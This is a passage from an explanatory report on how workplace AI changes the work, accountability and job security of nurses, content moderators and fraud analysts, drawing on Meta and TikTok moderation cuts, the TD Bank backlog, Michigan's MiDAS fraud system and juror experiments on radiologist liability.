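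### Accountability and the right to override

The American Nurses Association holds that nurses remain accountable for their practice when they use AI. International nursing organisations take a similar view and expect nurses to validate AI outputs, as Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing*. This protects nurses' professional standing, because someone who answers for a decision has a strong claim to be the one who makes it. But it can also leave them answering for a system they didn't choose and can't inspect.

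A panel of 12 experts examined this problem using the Association's 2025 code of ethics. One of the researchers, Patricia Ball Dunlap, explains in the University of Minnesota's *AI needs a nurse* that nurses who can't tell why an algorithm flagged a patient may find it harder to fulfil their duty to advocate for that patient. Beebe had the same complaint about the sepsis flag. The panel wanted nurses to help design and govern these systems as well as check their results.

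Unions have tried to secure for nurses the authority that should come with this accountability. National Nurses United demands that nurses be able to override AI when clinically appropriate, without threat of discipline or dismissal. The union says its 2024 contract with Mission Hospital in North Carolina prevents the hospital from using AI without union approval, according to Healthcare Brew.

Several contracts followed in 2026. About 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai in New York ratified agreements with AI protections on February 11, according to WTOP's *Union and New York hospital system reach a tentative deal* (2026). Nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian ratified theirs later that month, after a 41-day strike. WABC's *Last of NYC's striking nurses to head back to work* (2026) called this the first contract with protections against AI, but Mission Hospital's was earlier. In *Victory*,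 the nurses' union, NYSNA, claims only that such safeguards were new to its own contracts. In November, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital also won AI protections, according to Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

The NewYork-Presbyterian agreement allows a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation to use clinical judgment. But if AI directly reduces the number of employees, management only has to meet with the union and discuss ways to avoid the reduction. These details come from the World Socialist Web Site (2026), which opposed the deal as too weak but quoted its wording on job losses.

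A clause like this would have strengthened Hart's position against the charge nurse. Whether it would have helped Beebe is less clear, since Beebe's hospital already said that nurses could use their judgment. Such a right is easier to use if the contract also specifies whom a nurse must call, how soon that person must answer, and what happens to the nurse if the alert proves correct.

Montefiore's contract bars the hospital from requiring nurses to use AI that overrides reasonable clinical decisions. The first reported dispute over AI under the contract is about jobs. According to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026), the hospital eliminated the positions of 12 nurses in July and gave their work to a contractor, Datavant. The nurses had checked that patients' treatment was coded in a way that would satisfy insurers. The union filed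 a grievance because the hospital had not first met with it to discuss alternatives, which the contract requires if AI reduces staffing. Montefiore describes the tool as a nonclinical program for paperwork, and its executives say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the requirement to meet may not apply. An arbitrator could settle this dispute without deciding whether a nurse may refuse a sepsis protocol.

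## Content moderators: what work is left after automation?

Unlike nurses, content moderators can often act on their own judgment, removing a post or leaving it up without asking a supervisor. Their difficulties are more about which posts they still receive, how quickly they must judge them, and whether the platform will keep paying for their work.

### How posts reach a moderator

Moderators review posts that the classifier defers because it is unsure, posts that users have reported, and removals that users have appealed. Meta uses thousands of contract workers around the world to review flagged and reported content, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that supply them.

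Appeals often concern decisions that the software was confident enough to make by itself, so when a platform lets its software decide more posts, some of them come back to moderators later. Suppose a platform lets its software remove 20,000 uncertain posts a day that moderators used to check, and one author in ten appeals. The moderators have 18,000 fewer posts to judge, but each of the 2,000 that return may take longer, because the author disputes the removal and may have given a reason.

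### Meta's plan to replace outside moderators

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors to enforce its content rules. It said it would deploy the systems once they consistently performed better than its current methods.

Meta argued mainly that the new systems were more accurate than the review teams. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages.

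Money may also have played a part. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* summarises a Financial Times report in which insiders said Meta mainly wanted to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denies that this is the reason. The change could save billions of dollars.

Under Meta's plan, AI takes over repetitive reviews of graphic content, as well as areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People keep the most complex and consequential decisions, such as reports to law enforcement and appeals over disabled accounts. Meta doesn't promise in the plan that a person will hear an appeal about a single post.

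According to heise online, large language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review, and Meta expected them to handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026. These figures are for requests, so they don't mean that the number of reviewers had halved.

By November, Meta was reporting that its AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. If the 13% applies to each decision, the systems would make as many mistakes in total as people did once they judged about 15% more posts. That gives some support to an employee's warning, in Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026), that faster systems can make mistakes on a greater scale. The improvement probably also varies widely by type of content. If the systems make 60% fewer mistakes on sexual solicitation, they may be no better than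 people on some other types. Employees said the systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English.

### How many jobs have gone

Meta did not say in March how many contract jobs its plan would cut, so most of the definite numbers come from announcements at particular sites in Europe. The largest cut came before the plan, in 2025, when the Canadian company Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona after Meta ended its contract, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

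Covalen, a contractor in Dublin, moderates content and trains AI for Meta. It announced 420 job losses in November 2025 but then found other roles for about 100 people, according to The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026). In April 2026 it put about 700 more jobs at risk, which Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) attributes to Meta's strategy of using fewer outside suppliers. Some of these workers may have been training AI rather than moderating.

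Meta's own staff describe cuts too. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the Guardian as writing that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their people. A two-thirds loss would be a deeper cut than Harrison Dupré described. One unnamed employee said Meta was removing full-time employees who handle complex cases as well as low-paid contractors in Kenya. If that is right, Meta is losing some of the people best placed to make the difficult decisions that its plan reserves for humans.

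Meta has also had to retreat from part of its wider plan to replace staff with AI. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered. That decision concerned employees in general, not moderators specifically.

TikTok has mostly cut its own employees. In July 2025 it planned to close its Berlin trust and safety department of about 150 people and give the work to AI and outside contractors, according to Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2025). Workers went on strike that month and again in September. *Berlin TikTok staff strike over AI replacing jobs* (Burke, 2025) reports that TikTok said it was discussing the proposal with the works council, a body that German employees elect to represent them.

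The layoffs went ahead. An arbitration committee approved payments of at least €17,000 per person, with more for long service, children or a disability, according to Particle.news' *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set*. The union, ver.di, ended its campaign without the collective agreement it wanted, and the staff couldn't keep the work in-house.

A larger cut followed in Ireland, where TikTok announced plans in July 2026 to eliminate 667 posts, about 40% of its Irish workforce (Israel, 2026, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*). New posts would reduce the net loss to about 300, according to *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (The Irish Times, 2026). In an open letter that Israel quotes, the union said the threatened jobs included those of people who write the rules and specialists in child abuse, violent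 extremism and self-harm. This is not the routine work that supporters of deferral expect software to take over. In September TikTok told its Dublin staff about another round of layoffs.

### What 13 moderators told Bloomberg

Twelve of the 13 moderators whose interviews Bloomberg published in September 2025 said their AI tools made their work harder. The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* reproduces the interviews.

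Some moderators complained about bad AI suggestions. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a moderation company in Kazakhstan, said the suggestions were wrong about 80% of the time, so "we don't even look at them". Kevin, a pseudonymous moderator who screens African videos for TikTok, estimated that the system failed up to 70% of the time. In a video of a speeding car, it flagged the low fuel gauge instead of the speedometer, which showed 200 kilometres per hour. It might also label a young child as 17.

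A moderator can ignore a bad suggestion with little effort, but correcting one takes time. Kevin corrected the system's errors and added detailed labels. For a video of a fight, this meant answering questions about whether one person had raised a hand, how fast it came down, whether it hit the other person and whether there was blood.

Kevin thought these answers were training a replacement, partly because colleagues often had to review the same video. Managers had not said so. His suspicion is plausible, since The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta trains its moderation models on reviewers' past decisions. Another moderator, Peter, reported slurs that the software had missed and later noticed it catching some of them, including a derogatory word in Hausa.

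Interviews with thirteen people at several companies can't show how common these problems are, and Bloomberg doesn't say in the article how it found them. Their percentages are personal estimates, and people who expect to lose their jobs to a tool have a reason to dislike it. The interviews took place before Meta's 2026 rollout, so they are weak evidence about its newer systems.

The high failure rates could come from a fairly accurate system. Suppose software handles 1,000 posts. It decides 950 of them and gets 1% wrong, then passes the other 50 to moderators with suggestions that are wrong 80% of the time. The software is right on about 95% of all the posts, but the moderators see only the 50 on which it is usually wrong. The platform would do better to hide those suggestions, since they are useless to the moderators.

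### Accuracy scores and quotas

Employers typically score moderators on how many posts they handle and how often they decide correctly. In *The Trauma Floor*, a 2019 investigation for The Verge, Casey Newton described how this worked at Cognizant, which moderated Facebook posts in Phoenix. Auditors checked a sample of each moderator's decisions, and Facebook's target was 95% accuracy. Moderators could lose their jobs after a handful of errors in a week.

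Accuracy in such an audit means agreement with the auditor. This matters little for obvious posts, but competent people can disagree about satire or a veiled threat. As software takes over the obvious posts, more of a moderator's score depends on posts that are open to disagreement.

Small samples make accuracy scores depend heavily on luck. If an auditor checks 50 decisions a week, a moderator who is right 95% of the time will miss a 95% target in about 46% of weeks. Suppose the easy posts disappear, as the easy cases did in the invented fraud department, and the same moderator gets about 80% of the remaining posts right. That moderator would meet the old target about once every 15 years, so an employer that kept the target would have grounds to discipline almost everyone.

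Michael Nkoko, a former moderator at a Meta contractor, told Bloomberg that the AI removed posts for reasons that "just didn't make sense". The work changed as users appealed, but Nkoko still had to answer the usual number of tickets each day. Meta replied that mistakes made up a small portion of removed content.

Bloomberg's article doesn't describe any employer lowering a target because the posts had become harder, and Meta's plan doesn't address whether the people who keep the most complex decisions will get more time for each one. Employers may still have lowered their targets, and a platform could easily settle this by publishing its targets from before and after the change.

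### Does automation spare moderators the worst material?

Platforms present automation partly as a way to protect moderators. TikTok told Bloomberg that its moderators removed 60% fewer videos for shocking or graphic content as its technology handled more of those videos. Software can also turn upsetting images black and white, which researchers say is better for moderators' mental health.

How much distressing content a moderator sees appears to matter. In *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*, Spence and colleagues (2024) surveyed 213 moderators and found that those who saw such content more often reported more psychological distress and secondary trauma (symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering). A survey like this can't prove that the content caused the symptoms, but the pattern is what one would expect if it did.

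TikTok's 60% figure covers its whole workforce, so it doesn't show whether each moderator sees fewer graphic videos. If a platform cut both the graphic videos its moderators see and the number of moderators by 60%, each remaining moderator would see as many as before. If it cut the number of moderators by two-thirds instead, each would see 20% more.

The worst material can also take up a larger share of a moderator's day. Suppose that 5% of the posts in a queue are graphic. If automation removes 90% of all the posts but only 60% of the graphic ones, the graphic share rises to 20%. A moderator who reviews the same number of posts per shift then sees four times as many graphic ones, although the workforce as a whole sees 60% fewer.

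Meta's plan could reduce moderators' exposure to graphic content by giving repetitive reviews of it to AI. But people will still help decide what to report to law enforcement, and some of those reports are likely to involve child abuse or serious threats.

Some of the exposure to disturbing material may move to the people who train the AI. Annotation workers teach AI tools how to respond to disturbing prompts, according to The Journal. A worker in *‘We’re Just Getting the Crumbs Here’*, an article about the Covalen layoffs, described having to spend days "pretending to be suicidal or a pedophile". Moderators moved into this work may watch fewer violent videos without finding the job any easier to bear.

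### Contractors, discipline and injury claims

When a platform outsources moderation, another company employs the people who apply its rules. In Phoenix, Facebook set the accuracy target, but Cognizant employed the moderators and could fire them for missing it. When a platform ends a contract, the contractor handles the layoffs. According to Burke, ver.di argues that outsourcing lets TikTok avoid responsibility for fair pay and adequate psychological support.

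In the first round of layoffs, Covalen offered less severance than Meta's own employees were reportedly due. It offered the legal minimum of two weeks' pay per year of service plus one week, with weekly pay capped at €600, according to Communications Workers' Union's *Workers at outsourcing firm Covalen to take strike action* (2026). Someone with five years' service would get 11 weeks' pay, or at most €6,600. Meta's employees were reportedly due four months' pay plus two weeks for each year, or about 27 weeks' pay after five years.

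Contracting hasn't fully protected platforms from injury claims. In 2018 Selena Scola, who had moderated Facebook content through a contractor, sued Facebook in California over post-traumatic stress disorder. Facebook agreed in 2020 to settle the case for $52 million, covering 11,250 current and former moderators in four states. The settlement averaged about $4,600 per moderator before legal fees, with a minimum of $1,000 each and more for those with a diagnosis. Facebook also agreed to require better counselling from its contractors, but admitted no wrongdoing. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether a platform is responsible for a contractor's injured moderators.

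Kenyan courts have dealt with that question more directly. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator at the contractor Sama, sued Sama and Meta in 2022 over working conditions. More than 180 moderators brought another case in 2023 after losing their jobs, and a psychiatrist who examined moderators for that case diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of them. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it as a foreign company. A judge provisionally found in June 2023 that Meta was the moderators' primary employer, and the Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the cases against Meta could go ahead. Neither ruling decided whether Meta had to compensate the moderators.

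In a similar dispute over the Barcelona layoffs, a small union, FIST, asked a court in September 2026 to cancel the layoffs and have the workers rehired. It alleged that Telus and Meta were punishing staff for taking legal action, in some cases over the psychological toll of violent content. FIST also argued that the two companies formed a single corporate network. Meta's lawyer called their relationship "purely commercial", and both companies said the layoffs had economic causes. The larger unions had agreed to the redundancy package. The court gave no date for its decision.

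Meta's plan could make it harder for the company to distance itself from the remaining reviewers, if they are its own employees. When AI makes the decision, however, there may be no individual moderator to blame. One Meta employee told the Guardian that AI gave the company "plausible deniability". The employees gave the example of a change in late 2023 that drastically limited posts from people in Palestine, and suggested that using AI had helped Meta obscure it. Meta rejects the allegations of bias and says it has acted on an independent human rights review, for example by sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect.

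## Fraud analysts: who clears the queue?

Fraud analysts, like moderators, judge cases that software has picked out for them. Unlike moderators' cases, most of these turn out to be innocent, so analysts' work is largely closing alerts. Some analysts check payments while the customer waits. Others look for money laundering in bank accounts, often after the money has moved.

### From a payment to an alert

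An analyst at an online merchant can often settle a blocked purchase in one step. Money-laundering review takes longer and involves more people. A bank's monitoring software checks transactions against "scenarios", rules that describe suspicious patterns, such as repeated cash deposits just below the $10,000 at which an American bank must file a report. When the software finds a match, it creates an alert. A first-level analyst typically looks at the customer's history and either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator.

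The investigator works out whether the bank must send the government a suspicious activity report. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces the American rules, sets them out in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) concerning TD Bank. A bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money is illegal or the transaction has no lawful purpose. It generally has 30 days from first detecting the relevant facts. If the bank decides that the customer is too risky, another team closes the account.

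These alerts are not deferrals, because the software never decides whether a customer is laundering money. Investigators also report customers on suspicion, not proof, so they can be right to report someone who later turns out to be honest, and they may never learn which customers were guilty.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detection system produces mostly false alerts when fraud is rare. In an invented example, a bank processes 100,000 payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its software flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones. That makes 80 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so only 7.4% of the alerts are fraud. In general, the share of alerts that are correct is

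$$P=\frac{rs}{rs+(1-r)f}$$

where $r$ is the share of payments that are fraudulent, $s$ is the share of frauds the software flags, and $f$ is the share of honest payments it flags. When $r$ is tiny, almost everything depends on $f$:

| | Alerts per day | Frauds flagged | Share of alerts that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1,079 | 80 | 7.4% |
| Flags every fraud | 1,099 | 100 | 9.1% |
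| Flags half as many honest payments | 580 | 80 | 13.8% |
| Original system, twice as much fraud | 1,158 | 160 | 13.8% |

Hospitals have a milder form of the same problem. Sepsis affected 7% of stays in one study of Epic's model, whereas fraud affects 0.1% of the payments here.

If each alert takes six minutes, the original system creates about 108 hours of work a day. Sixteen analysts working seven hours each could keep up, but would have almost no spare capacity for a busy day.

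The low base rate also makes accuracy a poor measure of an analyst's work. Someone who closed every alert without reading it would be right 93% of the time but miss every fraud. An employer therefore has to count missed frauds separately, but with 80 frauds a day split among 16 analysts, each sees only about five.

### Do scores and explanations help analysts?

Showing analysts a model's fraud score can speed up their work. Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How can I choose an explainer?*, using practising fraud analysts, real transactions and a model already in use. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data with the model's score, or the data and score with an explanation of what had influenced the score. They were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score made them less accurate, and adding the explanation recovered only part of that loss.

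In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) then made the experiment more like the analysts' real job and found no evidence that the explanations added anything useful. Both studies predate banks' use of today's AI agents, which can retrieve records and write up a case instead of just listing the factors behind a score.

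If analysts have time to spare, the first experiment suggests hiding the score, at least until they have formed their own view. In a backlog, a faster but less accurate review may be worthwhile, because the minutes saved on one alert might let someone look at another that would otherwise wait too long.

The way engineers train a deferral system can make its score even less useful. Leitão and colleagues point out that if the model and the deferral rule learn together, the model can specialise in the cases it will keep and become useless on the ones it passes on. Its score would then be least reliable on the purchases that analysts see. The bank or merchant also could not sensibly rely on the model to take over those cases if analysts were suddenly unavailable.

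### What AI agents leave for people

Some banks now use AI agents for part of the first-level work. First National Bank of Omaha says its agents halve the time needed to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). An analyst may still have to make the decision after the faster research.

Other products close alerts themselves. Castellum.AI says its agent platform, launched in September 2026, resolves up to 95% of alerts from checks on sanctions, politically exposed people and bad press, and cuts review time by 83% (Cross (2026), in *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%*). These figures are the vendor's own, and the 95% may come from its best customer. If both figures apply to the same workload, the remaining 5% of alerts take 17% of the original time, so each takes more than three times as long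 as the average alert did before.

An agent like this adds a deferral policy to an alert system. One program raises the alert, and another closes it or passes it to a person. Suppose the bank in the example has first-level analysts who close 903 of the 1,079 alerts and pass on 176, of which 76 are fraud. If an agent made these decisions equally well, people would receive 84% fewer alerts. But if an investigator needs half an hour for each of the 176, total working time would fall by only 55%, from 196 hours to 88.

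The remaining analysts would have more interesting cases, since 43% would be fraud instead of 7%, but fewer easy ones to practise on. Junior analysts presumably learn what ordinary behaviour looks like by closing false alerts, and a bank that gives all of these to an AI agent may later struggle to find experienced investigators. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success in this work increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine-generated intelligence. That is hard to learn without seeing how the machine handles routine cases.

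Nobody would see the four frauds a day that the agent closed by mistake unless the bank checked its work. If analysts rechecked a random 5% of its closures, or about 45 a day, they would find a missed fraud about once every five days. At that rate, it could take them weeks to notice that the agent had got worse. The bank might instead ask one analyst to approve all 903 closures in a seven-hour day. The analyst would then have 28 seconds for each closure and be answerable for every mistake.

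The time saved could go towards more careful investigations, but vendors also sell these tools as an alternative to hiring. The software company Alloy sponsored American Banker's *The backlog that never shrinks* (2026), a webinar on how banks can use AI agents to clear backlogs "without adding headcount". A bank that follows this advice could end up with a fraud department like the one described earlier, where one person had 90 seconds for each hard case.

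### TD Bank's backlog

TD Bank, the American subsidiary of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, had long backlogs because it employed too few people. In October 2024 it agreed to pay $3.1 billion to settle allegations by the Justice Department, FinCEN and two banking regulators that it had failed to guard against money laundering (ABA Banking Journal (2024)). The bank and its American parent company also signed plea agreements with the Justice Department. TD admitted the facts in those agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.

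According to FinCEN, the head of the investigations unit reported in 2016 that the unit was short more than a dozen full-time employees, but recommended waiting to hire. Overtime in 2017 did not solve the problem. In 2018, the bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts, and analysts handled fewer than 60% of alerts within the target time. One manager noted that the bank "won't hire" more staff for their team.

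When a senior executive called the situation "really concerning" in 2019, the global head of anti-money-laundering proposed, among other things, to "scale back review or investigative rigor". TD also brought in contractors, whose work its employees described as shoddy and confusing. The backlog cleared in 2020, after the bank hired more full-time staff and offered overtime. By 2022 the anti-money-laundering department had fewer people than in 2020, although the number of alerts was still rising.

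Clearing the alert queue moved some of the work to the queue for closing accounts. As investigators got through more alerts, they found more customers to drop, and requests to close accounts rose by 62.5% in early 2019. Until about that summer, one employee reviewed all such requests for retail accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, accounts waiting to be closed received more than $5 billion. A bank that bought an AI agent to clear its alerts could create the same bottleneck if it didn't also add people at the later stages.

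The queue would have been even longer if the software had checked more transactions. TD excluded most cheques and all domestic transfers through the main American bank-to-bank network, leaving 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024, according to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* The bank added no new monitoring scenarios between 2014 and 2022. This kept costs down but gave analysts no chance to catch much of the laundering. Three laundering networks moved over $670 million through the bank, Attorney General Merrick Garland said in a speech transcribed in Rev's *Merrick Garland Announces Legal Actions Against TD Bank*.

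### Who took the blame at TD Bank

FinCEN mainly blamed the bank and its managers. It attributed the alert backlog to understaffing, and said the board of the American parent company knew about it but did not act in time. The manager it criticised most was the officer responsible for compliance with American anti-money-laundering law from 2019 to 2023, who had also recommended waiting to hire in 2016. TD removed the officer in May 2023.

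The officer was partly in a crumple zone. FinCEN found that the officer had no direct authority over the people who ran the monitoring software and daily operations, and that the bank's pay system discouraged the officer from spending money on compliance. But the officer did have some power, and gave the board overly optimistic forecasts about the backlog and listed keeping costs flat as an accomplishment in an annual self-assessment.

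According to FinCEN, managers ignored an analyst who highlighted a New York-area clothing company in a report. In 2020 the company was moving between $8 million and $20 million in cash through TD each quarter, even while the pandemic was hurting many cash businesses. The officer's only comment during this period was to ask for the report quarterly instead of monthly. Prosecutors later indicted a person connected with the company for taking part in an illegal money-transfer business.

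Some TD employees did get into trouble, but Garland said that five of them had been involved in one of the laundering schemes, which is different from misjudging an alert.

The TD case is evidence that blame does not always fall on the person nearest the decision, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary fraud departments. Regulators choose cases in which a bank has failed badly, and they aim to establish what the bank did wrong. If a manager disciplined an analyst for missing a target, or for closing an alert that turned out to matter, that might never appear in a public record. Enforcement cases are also a poor guide to how many alerts analysts usually handle or how stressful they find the work.

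### MiDAS: fraud findings without an analyst

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency went further than most banks and began letting software decide many fraud cases alone. The system, called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), cost about $47 million. FAST Enterprises sold it to the state, and CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project.

MiDAS followed logic trees to decide who had committed fraud, as Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) explains in its summary of a later court case. The system didn't use machine learning. When it flagged a possible problem, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Failing to return the form or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud.

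The data were often wrong too. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, MiDAS often accused people based on incomplete information because of a fault in importing records. The agency also spread quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter. If a person earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other seven, the employer would report $6,000 for the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is about $460 a week, so the person would seem to have been working while claiming benefits.

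The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015. Two years later it finished reviewing 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results. The last row of this table is calculated from the other two.

| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
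|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Fraud findings reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

Many accounts give 93% as the error rate for the automated findings, including the article by Crootof and colleagues and Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*. That figure comes from a first, partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December 2016. The partial review covered 22,427 of the automated cases (Associated Press, 2017). If the final review kept those results, the agency must have reversed about 75% of the automated cases it examined later.

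The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore often wrong about intent, which it had inferred from evidence such as an unanswered form. An investigator could at least try to ask the claimant what had happened.

Still, the two groups of cases may have differed, and the investigators had some of the same problems as the software. About halfway through the agency's review of cases with staff involvement, wage averaging had played a part in 72% of the reversals, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). A person who relies on the same misleading figures as the software is likely to repeat its mistake.

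### What claimants lost and what Michigan paid

Michigan demanded the alleged overpayment and a penalty of four times that amount. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 could owe $10,000. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that, besides losing wages and tax refunds, some people lost their homes to foreclosure or could no longer get a mortgage or sign a lease. Gilman puts the number of bankruptcies at more than a thousand. The Associated Press reported that the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people in July 2017.

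The state moved the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, to "special projects" in January 2017. There was often no individual investigator to blame, because the computer had made nearly two-thirds of the reviewed findings alone.

After its review, the state began refunding $20.8 million. It also paid $20 million to settle a class action named after claimant Grant Bauserman. A judge gave final approval on January 29, 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), more than eight years after the suit began. About 3,200 people joined the settlement (Bridge Michigan, 2024), averaging roughly $6,250 each before legal fees.

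Far more people than that had been wrongly accused. The settlement covered only those whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after March 9, 2015, and lawyers identified about 8,100 who qualified, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. People whose money the state had taken only before that date could get a refund but no share of the $20 million.

### The case against the contractors

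Another group of claimants sued FAST and CSG, the companies that had built MiDAS. The companies argued that they had only followed the state's orders. In 2021 federal judge David Lawson rejected that defence and let the case continue, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Judge* (2021). Lawson found enough evidence that FAST had contributed to taking people's property without a fair process, and wrote that the agency could not have developed MiDAS without CSG's work.

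The claimants had less success against the agency's supervisors. A federal appeals court ruled for the supervisors in 2023 because the claimants had not shown that the procedures broke any clearly established law.

The case against the contractors ended without a trial in January 2024, when the four remaining claimants dropped it (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). They received $180,000 in total (InsuranceNewsNet, *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*). If they shared it equally, each received $45,000, much more per person than in the state's settlement, though the total was less than 1% of what that settlement cost. FAST said the claimants had conceded that it was not responsible for any of the harm, and both companies said they would have won. The lawsuit therefore left open how much responsibility a vendor bears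 when a government agency asks it to automate accusations.

### After MiDAS, a human queue

A new Michigan law barred the agency from finding a claimant guilty of fraud without human verification, the Associated Press reported in January 2017. The pandemic then brought a surge of claims, and the agency relaxed some of its fraud checks to pay people faster. Criminals took an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars. When the agency restored the checks, some honest claimants had to wait while it verified their identities.

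By December 2022, about 800,000 fraud investigations were still open, and the agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, according to a state audit described by Michigan Capitol Confidential. Some of those claims were surely fraudulent, but honest claimants in the queue could also go without benefits before the agency had decided their cases, so there was no decision for it to reverse.

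## Who is blamed when a person follows or rejects the system?

The records of TD Bank and MiDAS show who took the blame for two failures, but not whether the software changed how much blame anyone received. Researchers can test this by describing the same mistake to different people and varying only what the AI did. Their experiments measure whether jurors think a professional was negligent, what colleagues and managers think of the decision, and how responsible the worker feels. These judgments can conflict. For example, a manager could still blame a nurse whom a jury would clear.

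### Jurors and the missed brain bleed

In 2025 Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist. AuntMinnie reported the results in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* About half read about a missed brain bleed and the rest about a missed cancer. Each juror read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

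| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, a correct flag from the AI clearly hurt the defence of a radiologist who missed the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, the result did not differ significantly from the result without AI, so making the same mistake as the AI gave the radiologist no clear benefit.

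Participants who learned the AI's error rate were more lenient. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein says that people often think of AI as magic and forgive a radiologist more easily once they know that AI makes mistakes. That may be right, but a 50% error rate is an odd excuse, because it means that half of all flagged scans are abnormal, which is a good reason to look at them very carefully.

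Error rates made much less difference in the cancer case. With only about 136 people in each group, gaps of 6 or 7 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

If jurors treated nurses the same way, error rates could help a nurse who had dismissed a correct sepsis alert. Most of the patients flagged by the newer Epic model did not have sepsis. But the nurse would have to get the figures from the hospital or the vendor, and either might also be a defendant.

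Participants also had fewer details than real jurors would, as 2 Minute Medicine points out. The percentages are therefore a better guide to what makes people more or less lenient than to how often radiologists would lose in court.

### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, published in March 2026. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke who needed a brain scan before receiving t-PA, a drug that can worsen bleeding. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

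In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and again with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. After a single reading, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% after two. That 52.9% is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when no AI was used, so reading twice seems to remove most or all of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

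The researchers did not test why. Carey suggests in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. That explanation fits the case poorly, because the radiologist rejected the AI's finding in both versions. Jurors may have given the radiologist credit for extra care.

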